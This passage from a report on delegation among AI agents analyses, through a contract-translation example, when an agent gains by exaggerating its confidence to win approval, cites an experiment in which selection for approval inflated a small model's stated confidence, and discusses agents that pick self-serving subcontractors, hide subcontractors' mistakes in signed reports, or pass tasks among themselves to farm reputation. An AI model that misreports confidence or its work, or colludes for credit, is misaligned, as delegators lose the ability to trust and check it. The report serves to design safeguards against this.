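The proof is short. If the most useful action has a 0.65 chance of success, an honest agent reports 0.65 and doesn't get approval. The agent can get approval by exaggerating or by doing something safer and less useful, such as translating only the standard clauses. With a strict threshold, any two of the three goals are compatible, as long as a safe enough alternative always exists.

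That much is almost true by definition. The more informative result concerns when exaggeration pays. Lovén and colleagues mostly use the Brier score, which penalises an agent by the square of the difference between its report and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent gains by exaggerating to reach the threshold if

reward for approval > (threshold − true chance of success)²

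where the reward is measured on the same scale as the penalty. For a true chance of 0.65 and a threshold of 0.8, the right-hand side is only 0.0225, on a scale where being certain and wrong costs 1. Even a small reward for autonomy can therefore outweigh the penalty for a false report.

A can sometimes allow for this by raising the threshold. If approval is worth 0.01 to B, a threshold of 0.9 works. When B's true chance is between 0.8 and 0.9, it reports 0.9 and gets approval. Below 0.8, B would lose more by exaggerating than it would gain from approval. A therefore approves the right jobs even though some reports are false. If approval is worth more than 0.04, no threshold works, because B will sometimes claim certainty when its true chance is below 0.8. This assumes that approval is worth the same on every job and that B doesn't switch to a safer action.

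Exaggeration is also slow to detect. The number of jobs needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so halving the exaggeration quadruples the number of jobs. By the paper's bound, about 270 jobs are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.15 with at most a 5% chance of each kind of error. A subtler agent could report its average success rate every time. If half its jobs have a 0.95 chance of success and half have 0.75, a constant report of 0.85 matches its record and always passes the threshold of 0.8, but doesn't help A decide which jobs to check.

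Lovén and colleagues suggest having a separate critic report confidence, one that has the same information as the agent but gains nothing from approval. Or an enforceable rule could require the agent to pass doubtful tasks to a more competent person or system. Both remedies give up some autonomy. The theorem covers only a scoring rule combined with an approval rule, not payments that the delegator sets freely, so it doesn't rule out the payment rule of Porter and colleagues, which makes honest estimates each candidate's best strategy.

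They tested the predictions on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, with 100 questions on arithmetic, facts and programming. For each question, a program chose among 32 of the model's answers using a formula that rewarded accurate confidence and, in some versions, confidence above a threshold. When the threshold reward was largest, the average Brier penalty rose by 41%. On questions where the model's true success rate was below a threshold of 0.7, 65.8% of the chosen answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% when the program made no selection. Two other small models showed the same pattern. The results confirm that selecting for approval favours inflated confidence. But because the program did the selecting, they don't show that a model trained under such rewards would learn to exaggerate.

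### Permissions that limit the damage

Checks can't undo every harm. If B sends A's price limits to the shipping company, A may find out only after the damage is done. A can reduce this risk by limiting what B can do. For sensitive work, Tomašev and colleagues recommend granting access only when a task needs it and ending it when the task is finished. The permission should also cover only specific operations. B might be allowed to read one contract but not to change it or open A's other files. These limits also protect A if B is willing but an outsider tricks it into misusing its access.

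Limiting access can help a lot even when misuse is unlikely. Suppose full access to A's files carries a 3% chance of a leak that would cost A 500, while access to only the one contract limits the loss to 5. The narrower access reduces the average loss from 15 to 0.15. If the fee is also held until delivery, the worst loss, from a missed deadline plus a leak, falls from 550 to 55. That could make the job acceptable to an owner that forbids any risk of losing more than 60.

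But a permission gives B no reason to work carefully, and B can miss the deadline without opening any forbidden files. A tight permission can even make failure more likely, for example if it expires before B has finished or excludes a document that B turns out to need. If the restriction lowers B's opportunity from 0.95 to 0.85 in A's original estimates, the degree of trust falls from 0.65 to about 0.58. With the fee held until delivery, that drop costs A about 8 on average, which is still less than the restriction saves A in losses from leaks.

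Tomašev and colleagues also propose automatically cutting off an agent's access when its reputation suddenly drops or a monitoring system detects suspicious behaviour. If B loses access on Thursday, A's files are safer, but A still needs a translation by Friday.

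## Passing work on, and recovering when an agent fails

After A hires B, B may hand some or all of the translation to a third agent, C. This is called sub-delegation, and it often makes sense, because C may know more about shipping law than B does. But A then depends on an agent that it didn't choose and may not know about. Tomašev and colleagues note that B may not want to reveal its supplier to its client.

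B may also choose C because it is better for B, even if it is worse for A. Suppose A pays 30 only for a correct translation. If B does the work carefully, at a cost of 20, it succeeds 95% of the time and earns 8.5 on average. C offers to do the job for 15, payable whatever the result, but succeeds only 80% of the time. Using C raises B's average earnings by 0.5, to 9, but lowers A's average result by 18, from 64 to 46.

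Instructions can also get lost when agents pass work on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an orchestrator that summarises a user's task and gives a sub-agent only a partial description. Similarly, A might ask B to use A's glossary, and B might not pass that instruction on to C.

### How reliability falls along a chain

Suppose B passes the contract to C, and C passes the legal definitions to D. Each does its part properly with probability 0.9, and A gets a usable translation only if all three do. If their failures are independent, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. For the overall chance to be 0.9, each agent would need to succeed with probability of about 0.965.

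| Agents in the chain | Chance of success if each reaches 0.9 | What each needs for 0.9 overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.965 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.979 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.990 |

This multiplication is wrong if an agent repairs the work it receives. Suppose C alone produces a usable translation 70% of the time, but B finds 80% of the bad ones and repairs 90% of those. The chance of success is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 92%, so adding B makes the result more reliable. The multiplication also gives too low a figure when failures coincide. If every failure in the three-agent chain comes from the same outage, which happens 10% of the time, the chain succeeds 90% of the time.

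### Who answers for the loss

A can reduce B's temptation to use a poor subcontractor by holding B responsible for the result, even when C does the work. Tomašev and colleagues propose that A should claim its loss from B under their agreement, and B should then claim from C under theirs. Section 2-210 of the Uniform Commercial Code, on which nearly every US state bases its sales law, applies a similar rule to people and companies. A party that delegates its performance is still liable if the contract is broken. The section covers goods, but US contract law generally applies the same principle to services.

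Even a small deposit could change B's decision. Using C raises the chance of failure by 15 percentage points. If B forfeits a deposit of 4 when the translation fails, using C therefore costs it an extra 0.6 on average, more than the 0.5 it gains. But that deposit would hardly compensate A, which is 120 worse off if the translation fails than if it succeeds.

A may bear part of the loss even if everyone honours their agreements. Suppose C's mistake causes A a loss of 120. C could pay 60, but B's contract with A limits B's liability to 40. A collects 40 from B, and B recovers it from C. A bears the other 80 and can't claim the 20 that C could still pay, because A has no contract with C.

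For longer chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person who started the task for new authority. An agent that accepts liability can cover losses only up to the amount it can pay. Stopping to ask takes time, and people who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

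Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, starts instead with the agent that receives the work. Under his Downstream Principle, an agent that is free to refuse another's work is responsible for accepting it. B would then be responsible for accepting C's translation, and A for accepting B's work. Burgess gives an AI agent's owner ultimate responsibility for the agent, but gives the end user final responsibility for using the whole chain. He expects terms and conditions to leave users with most of the risk, apart from serious bugs.

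This helps identify who could have stopped a bad translation, but it doesn't settle how A and B should divide a loss of 120. It is also hard on A if only a specialist could have found the mistake. Burgess accepts that negligence could shift the blame and that a chain of responsibility may have no unique end. His paper is a theory of causes, not a statement of current law, so A would be wiser to agree with B beforehand on who pays than to rely on it.

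### Reports on another agent's work

A usually can't inspect C's work, because A's agreement is only with B. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that B monitor C and send A signed reports, called attestations. B might report that C has finished a certain part, how good it was and how much computing time it took. When B delivers the translation, it attaches the signed records from further down the chain. A checks B's own work, and then whether B verified C's.

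A signature proves that the report came from B and that nobody has altered it since, but the report can still be false. B also has a reason to hide C's mistakes if B is liable for them. A third party could certify B's monitoring process, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest, though B might still skip the process on a particular job.

News of a problem can also get lost as it passes between agents. If C and B each notice and pass on a problem 90% of the time, A hears about a problem in D's work 81% of the time. With five such agents in between, A hears about it only 59% of the time. A could ask B for C's original file and check a few clauses itself, but B might refuse in order to protect its supplier.

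Reports also need to show that each agent had the authority to act. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a system at the end of a chain of delegation must be able to verify the whole path back to the original user, not just the identity of the last agent. This is harder when the chain spans several organisations, because their security systems all have to preserve the same information about who authorised what.

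### Limits on passing work on

A could forbid sub-delegation, cap the length of the chain or insist on approving each new agent. *Overlaying Governance* also allows approval by several principals, such as two out of three. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a party may generally delegate its work unless the contract says otherwise or the other side has a substantial interest in having the original party do it. A should therefore put any restriction in the contract.

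A can also require B to give C only the access C needs for its part of the job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that agents often pass on authority without explicitly narrowing it. An agent that only has to summarise a document, for example, shouldn't inherit permission to change it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes two ways to narrow access. B can ask a central server to issue a more limited digital pass or, without contacting the server, add restrictions to the pass it already holds. The second method suits agents that don't share a server.

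These limits apply only where a system enforces them. B could copy the contract into a message to an outside agent, and no check on A's files would prevent it. A cap on the length of the chain also applies equally to careful and careless subcontractors, and may force B to do work that a specialist would do better.

A's approval is of little use if A knows nothing about C. If A agrees to "any subcontractor B considers suitable", for example, it has technically consented to C without learning anything about it. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu warns against treating default settings or broad consent as real authorisation when people delegate to AI systems. Mateescu adds that oversight fails once a chain becomes too complex for the user to follow.

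### Sharing blame and finding better chains

When a chain fails, A has to decide which agents to trust less. In an example from *Sub-delegation and Trust* (Burnett and Oren, 2012), Alice asks Bob to book a hotel, Bob asks Charlie, Charlie asks Debbie, and Debbie books a bad one. A simple reputation system would lower Alice's trust only in Bob. Burnett and Oren simulated several ways for each agent to update its trust in everyone further down the chain. The two that seemed to work best were giving every agent full blame or credit and giving smaller shares to agents further down.

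The success of the decreasing shares is surprising, because Burnett and Oren had argued that Bob deserves less blame than Debbie. The decreasing shares may have worked because Alice's next decision is whether to ask Bob again, so her opinion of him affects her results more directly than her opinion of Debbie does.

Burnett and Oren point out that a group of agents can exploit full credit by passing a task among themselves before giving it to someone reliable, so that all of them get credit for the result. Under the beta estimate, four such successes raise a newcomer's score from 0.5 to 0.83, which is enough for A to hire it in the original example even though it has never translated anything. Decreasing shares discourage this because every extra agent reduces the credit the others receive.

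A also has to balance using agents that have done well against trying unfamiliar ones. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines. *Revisiting MAB based approaches to recursive delegation* (Oren, 2023) adapts several bandit algorithms to chains of delegation. In its small example, relettered to match this report, A can hire B or C. B always passes the task on to D or E, and C always passes it on to F. So far D has failed once, F has succeeded once, and nobody has tried E.

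If A looks only at the agents it hires, it sees one failure for B and one success for C, and will tend to choose C. But B could use E next time. Oren's version of an algorithm called Thompson sampling takes this into account:

1. For each agent that could do the work, A draws a random number from the beta distribution for that agent's record.
2. A gives each intermediate agent the highest number drawn for any agent it could pass the task to.
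3. A hires the neighbour with the highest number.
4. After the task succeeds or fails, the agents update the records.

If every agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, the chances of drawing the highest number are:

| Agent doing the work | Reached through | Record | Estimated reliability | Chance of the highest draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | B | 1 failure | 0.33 | 10% |
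| E | B | None | 0.50 | 30% |
| F | C | 1 success | 0.67 | 60% |

A therefore hires B 40% of the time, compared with about 17% under ordinary Thompson sampling, which would use only B's failure and C's success. The extra attempts give E a better chance to show its ability.

In Oren's simulations on random networks of 10, 20 and 50 agents, this version consistently did better than the ordinary one. But UCB1, an algorithm that favours options with few trials, did worse when it looked ahead, because it spent too much time exploring the many possible chains.

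In *An Adversarial Algorithm for Delegation*, Afanador, Baptista and Oren have each agent compare the expected reward for doing a task with that for passing it on. In random networks of 100 agents, their method reached a 98.5% chance of success, compared with 90.6% for ordinary Thompson sampling and 85.8% for UCB1. It settled on chains of only two agents. Afanador and colleagues think standard methods struggle because all the agents learn at once, so a neighbour's success rate keeps changing. But their method beat the next best one by only 1.1 percentage points. In *Delegating via Quitting Games*, Afanador, Oren and Baptista (2018) tested an earlier version on different networks, where it led by 2.1 points.

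These methods would be hard to use between companies. Oren assumes that agents can see the whole network, and he acknowledges that a real delegatee might take credit for a subcontractor's success or blame the subcontractor for a failure. The simulations also involve hundreds or thousands of tasks, while A may have only one contract to translate.

### Replacing an agent that fails

A can do more about a failure if it finds out early. Suppose A pays B only on delivery, and B has a 0.65 chance of success. Hiring B and waiting until Friday is worth 28 to A, less than the 40 it gets by working alone. Now suppose A asks for a draft on Wednesday, which reveals 80% of the failures in time for A to do the work itself. The plan is then worth

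0.65 × 70 + 0.28 × 40 − 0.07 × 50 = 53.2

The earlier deadline makes B worth hiring even though B is no more reliable. In a chain, every agent needs time for repairs. If each agent allows a day to check what it receives and the translation is due on Friday, C must deliver to B on Thursday and D must deliver to C on Wednesday.

If A can't do the translation itself, it can arrange a backup. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the original agreement name the backup, set its payment, and automatically transfer the task if the first agent misses a checkpoint. Suppose a backup charges 5 to stay available and another 30 on delivery, and has an independent 0.65 chance of success. With the same Wednesday check, the chance of a usable translation rises from 0.65 to about 0.83, and the plan's value to A rises from 28 to about 44.8. A pays to reserve the backup because an agent it first contacts on Wednesday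 may be busy.

A could instead auction the job again and charge B for any increase in price. If B agreed to do the work for 30 and the replacement charges 45, B pays the extra 15. This resembles the withdrawal penalties discussed earlier, but A and B don't have to estimate the penalty in advance. The price of a replacement will probably rise as Friday approaches, so B will pay more for leaving late. The method fails if B can't pay or nobody can finish in time, and A bears the loss if the replacement fails.

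Tomašev and colleagues warn that replacing agents too quickly can cause problems, since a task might bounce between barely qualified agents or one failure might trigger many new auctions. They suggest waiting periods before agents can bid again, higher fees for frequent reassignments, and limiting automatic replacement to reversible failures. If C has already sent a wrong translation to the port authorities, a better translator won't solve the whole problem, and a person may need to step in. Where a replacement is possible, the delegator should arrange it without disrupting the rest of the work, as agents do under the commitment mechanism of Nguyen and colleagues.

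### Hiring two agents for the same job

If A has no time to replace a failed agent, it can hire two from the start. As in the earlier example, two independent agents that each succeed 65% of the time have about a 0.88 chance of producing at least one usable translation. But they may not fail independently. Suppose a shared cause makes both fail 20% of the time, while each still succeeds 65% of the time overall:

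1. When the shared cause is absent, each agent succeeds with probability 0.65 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.81.
2. Both then fail with probability 0.1875², or about 0.035.
3. The chance of at least one success is 0.8 × (1 − 0.035), or about 0.77.

The second agent now adds 12 percentage points instead of 23. If A pays each agent 30 in advance, the plan is worth about 5.8, compared with 21.6 if their failures are independent and 17.5 if A hires one agent. Hiring more agents won't raise the chance of success above 0.8, because the shared cause makes all of them fail when it occurs.

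A also has to recognise which translation is usable. If it can't, it might hire three agents and accept whatever at least two of them agree on. If each agent independently has a 0.65 chance of being right, at least one is right about 96% of the time, but a majority is right only about 72% of the time.

#### Agents built on the same model

Two agents that run the same language model may misunderstand the same clause, even if they belong to different companies. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on a few underlying models could cause failures across a market of agents. Using models from different developers may help less than a delegator expects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When both models in a pair were wrong, coming from the same company increased how often they agreed by only about 7 percentage points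 on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, so using two of the best models may provide less protection than their individual scores suggest.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. GPT-4o is now an old model, and forecasting differs from translation, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found similar overlap on a legal test. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

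Two studies of AI-written code reported different results from voting among versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 48 versions of a program written by coding agents. The versions shared some faults, but taking the majority result from groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that voting produced less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Its best pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, below the 0.98 that the better model reached alone.

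The two results are compatible, because the first compares groups with the average version and the second compares a pair with its best member. If A knows which agent is best, it may do better to hire only that one. In a vote, two weaker agents can overrule the strongest, as in the reliability model in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026). If A can't tell which agent is best, hiring several protects it against choosing a particularly bad one.

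Agents with different models can still fail together. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) lists shared data, search indexes and tools among the possible causes. Two translation agents might use the same legal dictionary, which contains a wrong definition. Or both might pass the job to C, and A would pay twice for the same translation. A could ask each agent which model, reference works and subcontractors it uses, but may have no way to verify the answers.
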